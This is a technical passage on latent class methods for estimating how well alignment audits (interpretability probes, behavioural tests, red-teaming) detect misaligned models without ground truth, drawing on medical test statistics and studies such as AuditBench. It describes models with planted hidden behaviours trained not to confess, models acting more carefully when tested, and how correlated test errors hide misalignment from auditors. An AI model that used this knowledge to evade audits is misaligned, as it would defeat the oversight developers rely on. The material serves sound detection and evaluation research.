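### How much depends on the triple positives

Jaffe and colleagues describe a second way to find prevalence, which shows where the information comes from. They try different values for π, calculate the error rates for each from the covariances as above, and check how well the result fits the full set of counts.

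Suppose the auditor tries π = 0.30. The probe's sensitivity then comes out at 0.67 and its specificity at 0.94, and the other two tests' figures change similarly. These values reproduce every test's rate of positives and every pair's rate of agreement exactly. They fail only for the three tests together, predicting 583 cases positive on all three when the auditor counted 676.

A probe that catches 80% of real cases and one that catches 67% therefore differ by 93 triple positives in 10,000 cases. Anything else that adds or removes a few dozen triple positives, such as a kind of role-play that sets off all three tests, will change the estimates of prevalence and every error rate.

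Pepe and Janes write in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) that the estimators "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) likewise notes that the Dawid–Skene method cannot give a single answer without this assumption. In their own data on hearing tests, where the truth was known, Pepe and Janes found that the assumption was false and the estimates were too favourable.

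The formulas reproduce the results of a conventional fit on a real dataset. Walter and Irwig used a numerical search to fit the model to the three readers' findings on 1,692 chest X-rays. Readers 1 and 3 both found thickening of the lung lining in 53 men, when chance alone would have produced about 4. With all the counts entered, the formulas give V = 3.93, a prevalence of 5.4%, and a miss rate of 23.5% for reader 1. Walter and Irwig's search gave the same values.

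They put the standard error of reader 1's miss rate at 0.112. Two standard errors either side of the estimate gives a range of about 1% to 46%, which is too wide to be much use in judging the reader. The range is this wide despite the study's apparent size because, at a prevalence of 5.4%, only about 92 of the men had the condition.

### The mirror solution

The other root, a prevalence of 0.80, belongs to a second set of error rates that fits the counts exactly as well as the first. In this set the probe has a sensitivity of 0.10 and a specificity of 0.20, the behavioural test 0.05 and 0.40, and the red team 0.10 and 0.30.

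These are the original figures with the class names swapped. The statistical model divides the cases into two groups, but we cannot tell from the counts which group is misaligned. If the larger group is, then most cases are misaligned and all three tests are much more likely to flag aligned cases than misaligned ones. More data would not help, because both solutions give every pattern of test results the same probability.

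The usual way to resolve this ambiguity is to assume that each test is better than chance, meaning that it is positive more often on cases with the condition than on cases without it. Every d is then positive, so the third moment has the same sign as 1 − 2π. In the example the third moment is positive, so the prevalence must be 0.20.

Jaffe and colleagues need the assumption for only a majority of the tests. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* chooses whichever labelling agrees better with the judges' majority votes. The choice made no difference there because the purpose was to measure how uncertain each verdict was, and a probability of 0.99 is as uncertain as one of 0.01. But an auditor who chose the wrong labelling would clear the misaligned cases and flag the rest as misaligned.

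For most tests the assumption seems harmless, but a behavioural test could conceivably violate it. A model that was hiding something might behave more carefully in an obvious test than an honest model would, and so test positive less often. If only the behavioural test had this problem, its covariances with the probe and the red team would be negative, and the auditor could see that something was wrong. If red-teaming had it too, those two tests would covary positively with each other and negatively with the probe, and an auditor who trusted the majority would conclude that the probe had the problem. If all three tests had it, every covariance would be positive and the data would look normal.

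### The EM algorithm

The formulas are convenient for three tests with yes-or-no results, but in a small sample they can give impossible answers, such as a sensitivity above 1. Most researchers instead use the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, as Dawid and Skene did. It alternates between two calculations, each of which is easy given the result of the other.

The first calculation takes the current estimates of prevalence and the error rates and works out, for each pattern j, the probability w_j that a case with that pattern has the condition:

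w_j = π × a_j / (π × a_j + (1 − π) × b_j)

The second calculation treats each case as partly in one class and partly in the other. A case with w = 0.8 counts as eight tenths of a case with the condition and two tenths of a case without it. The new estimates then come from ordinary counting, where N is the total number of cases:

π = Σ n_j w_j / N

Se_P = (Σ n_j w_j over patterns with the probe positive) / (Σ n_j w_j over all patterns)

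1 − Sp_P = (Σ n_j (1 − w_j) over patterns with the probe positive) / (Σ n_j (1 − w_j) over all patterns)

The auditor calculates the other tests' error rates the same way, then puts the new estimates back into the first calculation and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, the procedure stops after 200 rounds, or earlier if no probability changes by more than one ten-millionth from one round to the next.

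Walter and Irwig took the algorithm's starting values from majority opinion. In the invented audit, this gives a starting prevalence of 0.173 and a probe sensitivity of 0.88, the same inflated figure that discrepant resolution gives. One round of EM lowers the sensitivity to 0.85, and a second lowers it to 0.84. Prevalence stays near 0.17 at first and then rises. After enough rounds, sensitivity reaches 0.80 and prevalence reaches 0.20.

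The X-ray data show the same effect. Reader 1 misses 14.5% of real cases if the majority verdict is taken as the truth, but 23.5% in the fitted model.

Jaffe and colleagues point out that EM is guaranteed only to reach a local maximum of the likelihood, a set of values that no small change can improve but that may be worse than another set elsewhere. This qualifies Dawid and Skene's description of EM as a "slow but sure" way to the maximum likelihood estimates. Jaffe and colleagues suggest using their own direct solution as the starting guess. An auditor can also run EM from many starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood.

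Pepe and Janes use the EM formulas to show that the estimated sensitivities and specificities will be right if the probabilities w_j are right, even if the assumptions that produced those probabilities were false. If shared errors push the w_j too close to 1 for triple positives and too close to 0 for triple negatives, every test will look more accurate than it is.

### What the results imply about a single case

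The w_j are also useful because they combine all the evidence on a case into one probability, which the auditor can calculate by multiplying odds. At a prevalence of 20%, the odds that a case has the condition are 0.25 before any test. A positive result multiplies the odds by Se / (1 − Sp), which is 8 for the probe, 12 for the behavioural test and 7 for the red team. A negative result multiplies them by (1 − Se) / Sp, which is 0.22, 0.42 and 0.33 respectively.

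| Probe | Behavioural test | Red team | Combined multiplier | Probability of the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 672 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 32 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 24 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 19 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.008 |

An "either" composite of the three tests would treat the first seven rows alike, although their probabilities range from 0.14 to 0.99. The last row also lets the auditor estimate how many real cases passed every test, which no composite could do. With a probability of 0.008 over 6,204 cases, the estimate is about 48.

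The probabilities depend on the prevalence. If only 1% of cases had the condition and the tests' error rates stayed the same, a case positive on all three tests would have the condition with probability 0.87, and a case positive on only the behavioural and red-team tests would have it with probability 0.16.

Jaffe and colleagues leave prevalence out when they combine results. Their rule assigns each case the status that makes its results more likely, so it judges the condition present whenever the combined multiplier is above 1. It would therefore flag all 876 cases where only the probe is positive, although 684 of them are false alarms. In the invented audit, the rule would catch 88% of real cases, compared with 79% for a majority vote, but it would make almost twice as many mistakes (1,068 against 576). It suits an auditor who would much rather raise a false alarm than miss a real case.

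Jaffe and colleagues tested their rule on data with known answers. In one test, ten classifiers, each trained on its own 200 examples, sorted 19,000 events into gamma rays and background noise. The rule did about two percentage points better than an earlier one with cruder weights, and both clearly beat majority voting. This is encouraging because the classifiers' errors were certainly not independent. But the test measured how good the combined verdicts were, and they can be good even when the estimated sensitivities behind them are inaccurate.

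### How much the interpretability test adds

Interpretability work is expensive, so a developer may reasonably want to know whether a probe adds anything to the results of the behavioural test and the red team. The probe's sensitivity and specificity aren't enough to determine this, because even an accurate probe adds little if the other tests already settle most cases.

Ling, Pai and colleagues (2014), in *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test*, showed how to measure what a new test adds when no one knows the true condition of each case. Their measure was the integrated discrimination improvement (IDI). A useful new test should raise the estimated probability of the condition for cases that have it and lower that probability for cases that don't, and the IDI is the sum of the average rise and the average fall. Calculating it normally requires knowing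 which cases belong to each group, but a latent class model provides the expected share of each group within every pattern of test results.

In the worked example, prevalence is 30%, the old test has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90, and the new test has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. A patient who is positive on the old test has a 0.75 probability of disease, which rises to 0.96 if the new test is also positive and falls to 0.41 if it is negative. A patient who is negative on the old test has a 0.13 probability, which rises to 0.54 if the new test is positive and falls to 0.03 if it is negative. When each combination of results is weighted by how often it occurs, the probability rises by an average of 0.17 among patients with the disease and falls by an average of 0.07 among the rest. The IDI is the sum of these two changes, 0.24.

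In the invented audit, with only the behavioural test and the red team, the average probability is 0.614 among cases with the condition and 0.097 among the others. Adding the probe changes these to 0.758 and 0.060, for an IDI of 0.18. The IDI is 0.13 for adding the red team to the other two tests and 0.12 for adding the behavioural test. So the probe contributes the most here, although the other two are also worth having.

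A count of mistakes may be easier to act on. If the auditor classes a case as misaligned when the probability of misalignment is above one half, they will be wrong about 1,200 cases without the probe and 576 with it. The developer can weigh 624 fewer mistakes against the cost of 10,000 probe runs.

Ling and colleagues also counted correct classifications, using data on latent tuberculosis infection, which has no gold standard test. The old test was a skin test and the new one a blood test. Among 719 health workers in India, they estimated that the skin test alone classified 85% correctly, and that counting a person as infected if either test was positive would raise this to 94%. Among 1,218 health workers in Portugal, they estimated that the skin test alone classified only 61% correctly, because many had been vaccinated after infancy, which can cause false positives. The best rule there was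 to count a person as infected only if both tests were positive, which classified 82% correctly. The blood test helped in India mainly by catching infections the skin test missed, and in Portugal mainly by correcting its false positives. A probe's value could vary between developers in the same way, depending on whether their other tests tend to miss misalignment or detect it where there is none.

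Ling and colleagues had only two tests, so the counts alone could not determine all the unknown quantities, and they had to add outside information about the skin test's accuracy. In simulations, the method worked well when they supplied a range centred on the true value. When they instead fixed the first test's sensitivity at 0.80 and its specificity at 0.925, although the true values were 0.70 and 0.90, the estimated IDI was 0.17 below its true value of 0.30, and none of the 95% intervals contained the true value.

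Critics of the IDI point out that it can be inflated by a badly calibrated prediction model, one whose probabilities don't match the real frequencies. Ling and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that nobody had studied it where there is no gold standard. An auditor would have particular trouble detecting bad calibration, because checking for it normally requires known outcomes.

In the simulations with independent errors, a new test no better than a coin toss had an estimated IDI close to zero. But when the two tests shared errors and the fitted model ignored this, a new test with a true IDI of 0.24 had an estimated IDI of 0.41. If a probe and a behavioural test misclassify the same transcripts, a developer could likewise overestimate how much the probe adds, and pay for one that mostly repeats the behavioural test's findings.

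## How many tests, populations and cases the model needs

Ling and colleagues needed outside information because two tests on one group of people leave too many unknowns. The error rates were not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind would not fix each rate at a single value.

### Counting the unknowns

K yes-or-no tests can give 2^K patterns of results. The shares of these patterns must add up to 1, so the data supply 2^K − 1 free frequencies. A latent class model with independent errors has 2K + 1 unknowns: the prevalence and two error rates for each test. Two tests therefore supply three free frequencies for five unknowns.

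Suppose the auditor in the invented audit had only the probe and the behavioural test. Both are positive on 1,000 cases, only the probe on 1,400, only the behavioural test on 600, and neither on 7,000. One explanation is that the behavioural test is perfect, the prevalence is 16%, and the probe has a sensitivity of 0.625 and a specificity of 0.83. Another is that the probe is perfect, the prevalence is 24%, and the behavioural test has a sensitivity of 0.42 and a specificity of 0.92. Both explanations fit all four counts exactly, as do the true values.

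Three tests supply seven frequencies for seven unknowns, which is why the formulas could recover every error rate. A solution requires at least as many frequencies as unknowns, but having that many doesn't guarantee one, as the coin toss showed.

Three tests also leave no data for checking the fit. Suppose 100 clean cases that passed every test are replaced by 100 role-play cases, also clean, that set off all three. The formulas still reproduce all eight counts exactly, but their estimate of the behavioural test's sensitivity rises from 0.60 to 0.64. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the tests' errors were independent. A fourth test would supply 15 frequencies for nine unknowns, so the auditor could use the remaining six to check the fit.

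If an auditor has only three tests, keeping the probe's score may help. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) shows that three conditionally independent measurements can identify the classes even when they are continuous scores, and its proof divides the scores into bands. If the auditor sorts the probe's scores into low, medium and high and leaves the other tests as they are, there are 12 patterns and 11 free frequencies. Describing the probe now takes two numbers in each class instead of one, so there are nine unknowns, and two frequencies are left for checking the model.

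All these counts assume that the tests' errors are independent. If the tests could depend on one another in any way, each class would need its own 2^K − 1 frequencies, and there would be more than twice as many unknowns as data points. Toft, Jørgensen and Højsgaard (2005), in *Diagnosing diagnostic tests*, conclude that adding tests or populations cannot solve this problem.

### Two tests in two populations

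Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate error rates with only two tests. The researcher applies both tests to samples from two populations with different prevalences, and assumes that each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations. Each population provides three independent frequencies. The resulting six frequencies are used to estimate six unknowns, which are the four error rates and the two prevalences.

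| Design | Free frequencies | Unknowns | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tests, one population | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Four tests, one population | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Two tests, two populations, same accuracy | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Two tests, three populations, same accuracy | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Three tests, two populations, same accuracy | 14 | 8 | 6 |

To see how the second population helps, recall that d is a test's rate of positives among cases with the condition minus its rate among the others. If the probe's accuracy is constant, its overall rate of positives differs between the populations only because prevalence does, so the difference is (π₂ − π₁)d_P. The same holds for the behavioural test. Within each population, the covariance of the two tests is π(1 − π) × d_P × d_B, as before. Dividing each covariance by the product of the two differences cancels the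 d's:

C₁ = π₁(1 − π₁) / (π₂ − π₁)²

C₂ = π₂(1 − π₂) / (π₂ − π₁)²

These are two equations in two prevalences, and some algebra gives

π₂ − π₁ = 1 / √(1 + 2(C₁ + C₂) + (C₂ − C₁)²)

π₁ + π₂ = 1 − (C₂ − C₁)(π₂ − π₁).

Suppose one family of models has a prevalence of 10% and another 40%, and the probe and behavioural test keep their usual accuracy in both. The probe is positive on 17% of the first family and 38% of the second, and the behavioural test on 10.5% and 27%. The covariances are 0.03465 and 0.0924, and the product of the two differences is 0.21 × 0.165 = 0.03465. So C₁ is 1 and C₂ is 2.67, which makes the difference in prevalence 0.30 and the sum 0.50. The prevalences are 0.10 and 0.40, as they should be. Dividing the probe's 0.21 by 0.30 gives d_P = 0.70, and its error rates follow. (There is a mirror solution here too, and the auditor again has to assume that the tests are better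 than chance.)

Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. The two populations were 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 people from a sanatorium in Missouri. They estimated a prevalence of 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium, and miss rates of 3.4% for Mantoux and 3.1% for Tine. The sanatorium study had also measured the miss rates directly in 362 patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis, and found 3.0% for Mantoux and 3.3% for Tine.

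This agreement is reassuring about the miss rates, but it hardly tests the assumption of constant accuracy. The school sample is estimated to have contained only about 15 infected people, so nearly all the information about sensitivity came from the sanatorium. A much cruder method gave almost the same answers for the Tine test. It treated Mantoux as perfect and took the Tine test's false-positive rate from the school and its miss rate from the sanatorium. When the prevalences are this extreme, the estimates depend little on the assumption.

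The method depends more on the assumption when the prevalences are closer together. Its estimates also become less precise, as Toft and colleagues show by simulation. With 5,000 cases in each family and prevalences of 10% and 40%, the probe's rate of positives differs by 0.21 between the families, with a standard error of about 0.009. If the prevalences were 10% and 15%, the difference would be only 0.035, with a standard error of 0.008. The formulas divide by this difference, so they can't be used if the prevalences are equal.

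### Whether accuracy stays constant

Veterinary researchers often use the method, and look for populations that differ in prevalence but not in anything that would affect the tests. *Evaluation of the accuracy of the IDvet serological test for Mycoplasma bovis* divides New Zealand's cattle by island. Farmers mostly move livestock within an island, so infection clusters by island, and there is no obvious reason why a blood test would work better on one than the other. Even so, the paper repeats a description of such models as "weakly identifiable", meaning that the estimates can be very sensitive to the assumptions.

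*Latent class evaluation of the performance of serological tests*, on brucellosis in Tanzanian livestock, calls the assumption of equal performance across populations "difficult to meet". One reason is that herds may differ in how many animals carry other bacteria that cause false positives. Role-play could cause the same problem in an audit of AI models. If customers of one model write more fiction with it than customers of another, a probe may raise more false alarms on the first model even if it works the same way on both.

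Model families or training methods are the obvious populations for an alignment audit, since they probably differ in the prevalence of misalignment. But training that changes this prevalence may also change how easily a test detects the misalignment that remains.

The best evidence on this comes from models with planted behaviours. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours include flattery, hallucinated citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from transcripts that demonstrated it, and half from invented documents that described it. All were then trained not to confess, in one of two ways. The weaker method showed the model example answers that gave nothing away, and the stronger one also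 penalised confessions.

The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. By default it could only chat with the target, and Sheshadri and colleagues compared this with 12 configurations that each added a tool. They ran each of the 13 configurations 16 times on every model, for a total of 11,648 runs. At the end of each run the auditor made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

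The default agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, scaffolded text completion, raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a second language model writes many openings, and the target continues them as raw text, outside the usual chat format. The tool's success rate differed greatly between training methods. It was 86.6% on the document-trained models with the weaker training against confession and 82.6% on those with the stronger. Since the four groups are the same size, the average on the transcript-trained models must have been about 31%. On the transcript-trained models with the stronger training, no tool beat the default agent by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 tools did worse than using none.

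The effect of tools that read or alter the models' activations also depended on the training. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, these tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 on transcript-trained ones.

These success rates are not sensitivities, because the agent knew there was a behaviour to find and had to name it, which is harder than giving a yes or no. It also had ten guesses, which makes the task easier. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the experiment could not measure how often the agent would have wrongly flagged a clean model. Still, an auditor who used these two training methods as the two populations and assumed that a test like this was equally sensitive in both would very likely be wrong by a wide margin.

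A test's sensitivity also depends on the kind of misbehaviour. In default runs, the agent found the animal-welfare behaviour, in which a model withholds information from users who might harm animals, 60 times out of 64. It found undue deference to users only 17 times out of 64. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool, the agent found deference in 41 runs but animal welfare in only 37. If an older family of models mostly had one fault and a newer family mostly had the other, the sensitivities of the tests with and without transcripts would move in opposite directions.

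Some of AuditBench's models were easier to audit than others, and this may not be only because they misbehaved more. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, by seven methods. ("Model organism" is the field's name for a model with a planted behaviour.) They adjusted the training until the models with a given quirk showed it about equally often, but the interpretability results still varied widely. They also trained new models of a different type to imitate the outputs of the first ones, again matching how often the quirk appeared. Their auditing procedure used an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. It identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% of the time in the imitators.

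This finding complicates the use of Hui and Walter's method, because an interpretability test could be more sensitive to one group than the other even when a behavioural test is equally sensitive to both. The quirks were harmless and the models had only about a billion parameters, so the gap may be a different size in a frontier model, but there is no obvious reason it would disappear.

Auditors may be unable to predict which population of models is harder to test and correct for the difference. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted biases about patients' race, gender or age in a medical question-answering model and audited 163 resulting versions. One of their tools, which lists the words that a model's activations most favour, revealed more about the race bias in versions that kept more of their medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but less about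 the gender bias in versions that kept more of their chat ability (−0.40). These results, which Wang and colleagues point out are only correlations, give no general rule for how a test's sensitivity changes with the quality of the model.

### An exact fit with the wrong answer

In the earlier example, the two families have prevalences of 10% and 40%. If the probe's sensitivity is 0.80 in the first family but 0.65 in the second, and nothing else changes, the probe is positive on 32% of the second family instead of 38%. Both tests are positive on 15.9% of that family. The covariance between the tests there falls to 0.0726, C₁ becomes 1.40 and C₂ becomes 2.93.

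| Quantity | True value, first family | True value, second family | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.135 and 0.423 |
| Probe sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Probe specificity | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Behavioural test sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Behavioural test specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The estimate is below both 0.65 and 0.80, although one would expect it to fall between them. The estimates still reproduce all six frequencies exactly, so the auditor gets no warning. With this design, the auditor is warned only when an estimate is impossible, such as a negative false-positive rate, and every estimate here is plausible.

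If we swap the two sensitivities, so that the probe catches 65% of real cases in the first family and 80% in the second, the estimated sensitivity is 83%, which is higher than both.

Branscum, Johnson and colleagues (2009), in *On the Interpretation of Test Sensitivity in the Two-Test Two-Population Problem*, found the same pattern in simulations. When neither test was perfectly specific, the estimated sensitivity fell outside the range between the test's true sensitivities in the two populations, and the estimates of prevalence and of the other test's specificity were also wrong. Toft and colleagues had found that the estimate could be biased towards the sensitivity in the population with the higher prevalence, but in the example it went past that value.

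Branscum and colleagues found that when one test was perfectly specific, the estimated sensitivity was close to a weighted average of the two true sensitivities. For example, if the behavioural test never gave a false alarm, every case it flagged would be real. With equal samples from the two families, the probe would be positive on 68% of the flagged cases. This average lies between the probe's sensitivities in the two families, though it may describe neither family well. Without a perfectly specific test, the only remedy Branscum and colleagues know of is to use outside information about at least two of the unknowns.

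If an auditor has three tests that err independently, each population provides enough information to estimate the tests' accuracy without data from the other. The auditor can then check whether accuracy is constant across populations instead of assuming it, by estimating the probe's sensitivity separately in each family and comparing the two figures.

The check requires more data. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* describes a planned trial of a tuberculosis test for vaccinated and unvaccinated cattle. Assuming that the test is equally accurate in both groups would cut the required sample from about 80,000 to about 40,000. But if the assumption were false, the gain in power would be "spurious", because the shared estimate would be too high for one group and too low for the other. The paper recommends planning for separate estimates unless researchers are confident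 that the groups are similar.

### How many cases

So far the frequencies have been exact, as if the sample were unlimited. AuditBench has 56 models, which is large for this field. If the invented audit had covered 56 cases instead of 10,000, with the same prevalence and error rates, the expected counts would be as follows.

| Probe | Behavioural test | Red team | Expected in 10,000 cases | Expected in 56 cases |
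|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 676 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 324 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 524 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 876 | 4.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 204 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 396 | 2.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 796 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6,204 | 34.7 |

Four of the eight expected counts are below three, and the estimates depend heavily on them. The auditor should expect about one case that is positive on the behavioural test and the red team but negative on the probe. Such cases are the main evidence that the probe misses misaligned cases. One more of them than expected would lower the probe's estimated sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.65 and raise the estimated prevalence from 20% to 25%.

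In this example, the standard error of the probe's estimated sensitivity is about 1.65/√N for N cases, using the usual large-sample approximation. With 56 cases it is 0.22, so a range of two standard errors either side of 0.80 would run from 0.36 to above 1. With 500 cases the standard error is 0.07, and with 5,000 it is 0.02. An auditor who knew each case's true status would need less than a third as many cases for the same precision.

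Statisticians who test these methods by simulation generally use more than 56 cases. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated datasets with 500 people, five tests and 50% prevalence, so about 250 people in each dataset had the disease. In a sample of 56 cases at 20% prevalence, about 11 would have the target condition.

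To bring the standard error down to 0.05, the auditor would need about 1,100 cases. If each case is a whole model and a developer releases ten a year, collecting them would take more than a century. Low prevalence increases the number needed. At a prevalence of 1%, even an auditor who knew each case's true status would need 6,400 cases to reach the same precision, because only 64 of them would have the condition.

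### Thousands of episodes from a few models

Auditors can easily collect 10,000 episodes of behaviour, but these will usually come from only a few models. As with neighbouring checkpoints, a probe that is wrong about one episode will probably be wrong about others from the same model. The likelihood counts each of these repeated errors as independent evidence.

AuditBench gives some idea of how strong this clustering can be. If every default run had the same 35.5% chance of success and the runs were independent, a set of 64 would contain about 23 successes and seldom more than 31, but the animal welfare set had 60. A researcher who treated all 896 default runs as independent cases would be badly overconfident, because much of the variation is between the 14 behaviours and the 56 models, and repeating the runs adds no new behaviours or models.

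Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this. If each model supplies m episodes, and the test's errors on two episodes of the same model have a correlation of ρ, then N episodes are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 10,000 episodes from five models and a correlation of only 0.05, that comes to 99. Collecting more episodes from the same five models would hardly help, since the figure can never exceed 5/0.05 = 100. Fifty models with 200 episodes each would be worth about 900.

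Training more copies of a model may not add much either. Szablewski and colleagues retrained one set of models twice, with the same data in a different order, and the interpretability scores barely changed. They reasonably present this as evidence that their other results were not due to chance, although they tested only one quirk, which was hard to detect. The result suggests that three such copies provide little more information than one. Constant accuracy is most believable for the copies that are most alike, but those copies will probably have almost the same prevalence, so they could not serve as Hui and Walter's two populations, which must differ in prevalence.

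*Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae*, a study of a bacterial infection in food animals, stresses that latent class estimates depend on choosing a statistical model that matches the structure of the data. For an audit, this could mean letting each AI model have its own prevalence and error rates, drawn from a common distribution. The margins of error would then reflect the uncertainty more accurately, but they would be very wide because the auditor would have only five AI models from which to learn how error rates vary.

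The difficulty is smaller for an auditor who only wants to measure the probe's accuracy on episodes from one model in one kind of work, because it then doesn't matter that other models might give different results. Ten thousand episodes could be enough, provided they are not minor variations on a few dozen prompts. The resulting sensitivity would apply only to that model in that kind of work, and the auditor would have to measure it again when the developer released a successor.

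## When tests err together

Two tests can make the same mistake on the same case, as when the probe and the behavioural test both miss a subtle deception or both flag a harmless piece of fiction. Statisticians call tests conditionally dependent if, among cases of the same true status, one test's result helps predict another's. Nearly every estimate so far has assumed that there is no such dependence.

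The covariance between two tests' results within a class measures how strongly the tests depend on each other in that class. In the invented audit, the probe catches 80% of misaligned cases and the behavioural test catches 60%. If their errors are independent, both are positive on 0.80 × 0.60 = 48% of those cases. If both are positive on 54%, the covariance is 0.54 − 0.48 = 0.06. It can't exceed 0.12 here, because both tests can be positive on at most the 60% of cases that the behavioural test catches.

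### Why an audit's tests would share errors

The most likely source of dependence is the strength of the behaviour. In medicine, every test tends to detect severe disease and miss mild disease. Suppose half of the misaligned cases are blatant and half are subtle. The probe catches all the blatant cases and 60% of the subtle ones, and the behavioural test catches 90% and 30%. Their overall sensitivities are still 0.80 and 0.60, and their errors are independent within each half. Both tests are positive on 90% of the blatant cases and 18% of the subtle ones, an average of 54%, so the covariance across all misaligned cases is 0.54 − 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.06.

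Tests can also raise false alarms together. Keddie and colleagues point out that other parasites may set off several tests at once in people without the disease. In an audit, role-play by an aligned model could do the same, particularly if the probe reads activations from the same transcripts that the behavioural test scores.

A shared judge can also make tests err together. If one language model scores both the behavioural scenarios and the red team's transcripts, any kind of text it misclassifies will produce errors in both tests. This can happen even if the tests look quite different to the auditor, who chose the scenarios for one and hired attackers for the other.

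Red-teamers who can see the probe's scores also create dependence. Suppose they find 80% of the misaligned cases that the probe flags, but only 30% of those it misses. Their overall sensitivity is still 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.70. The probe and the red team are now both positive on 64% of misaligned cases, instead of the 56% expected under independence, so their covariance is 0.08.

Dependence can also be negative. A behavioural test might mainly catch clumsy models, while a probe mainly catches models that plan their concealment. The two tests would then agree less often than independent tests would, and the biases described below would be reversed.

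### What a covariance of 0.06 does to the estimates

Suppose the probe and the behavioural test have a covariance of 0.06 among misaligned cases, and nothing else in the invented audit changes. Each test is positive as often as before, but the number of cases positive on all three rises from 676 to 760, and the number positive on only the behavioural test and the red team falls from 204 to 120.

The formulas for three independent tests still reproduce all eight counts exactly, but they give a prevalence of 0.173 instead of the true 0.20. They overestimate the probe's sensitivity as 0.91 instead of 0.80, and the behavioural test's as 0.69 instead of 0.60. They also give the red team's specificity as 0.88 instead of 0.90, even though its errors are independent of the other two tests' errors.

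The fit is exact because a different population would have given the same counts. In effect, the fitted model moves 270 of the 2,000 misaligned cases into the aligned class. The probe and the behavioural test flag these 270 no more often than they flag aligned cases. With them gone, both tests seem to catch a larger share of the remaining misaligned cases. The red team still finds 70% of the 270, or 189 cases, and the fitted model counts those as false alarms.

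This matters most for the cases that pass every test. They now include 84 misaligned cases, up from 48, because when one test misses a case, the other is now more likely to miss it too. The fitted model's estimate is 15, so the dependence makes the audit look safer even though it is less safe.

The table adds three variations. The first uses a covariance of 0.09. In the second, the shared errors are false alarms. The probe and the behavioural test have a covariance of 0.02 among aligned cases, which gives the same correlation (0.31) as a covariance of 0.06 among misaligned cases. In the third, the strength of the behaviour also affects the red team, which finds 90% of blatant cases and 50% of subtle ones.

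| Quantity | True value | Covariance 0.06 | Covariance 0.09 | Shared false alarms | Strength affects all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Probe sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Behavioural test sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Red-team sensitivity | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Probe specificity | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
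| Behavioural test specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Red-team specificity | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

At a covariance of 0.09, the behavioural test wrongly appears more sensitive than red-teaming. An auditor who could run only one of them and wanted the more sensitive would therefore choose the wrong test. Shared false alarms instead raise the estimated prevalence of misalignment, because the statistical model classifies some aligned cases as misaligned. Red-teaming is correctly negative on most of those cases, so it appears to miss real misalignment.

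The last column is probably the most realistic, and also the most worrying. All three tests look much more sensitive than they are. In that population, 140 misaligned cases pass every test, but the fitted model estimates about three.

None of these fits would alert the auditor to a problem. The formulas give an impossible answer, a probe sensitivity of 1.02, only when the covariance is near its maximum of 0.12.

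### Hearing tests with a known answer

Results from real data with a known answer look worse than the invented figures. Pepe and Janes fitted the three-test model to results from 666 subjects who had taken three tests of hearing impairment. A gold standard had also established which subjects were impaired, so Pepe and Janes could check the model's estimates.

| | True sensitivity | Estimated sensitivity | True specificity | Estimated specificity |
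|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Test 2 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Test 3 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.69 |

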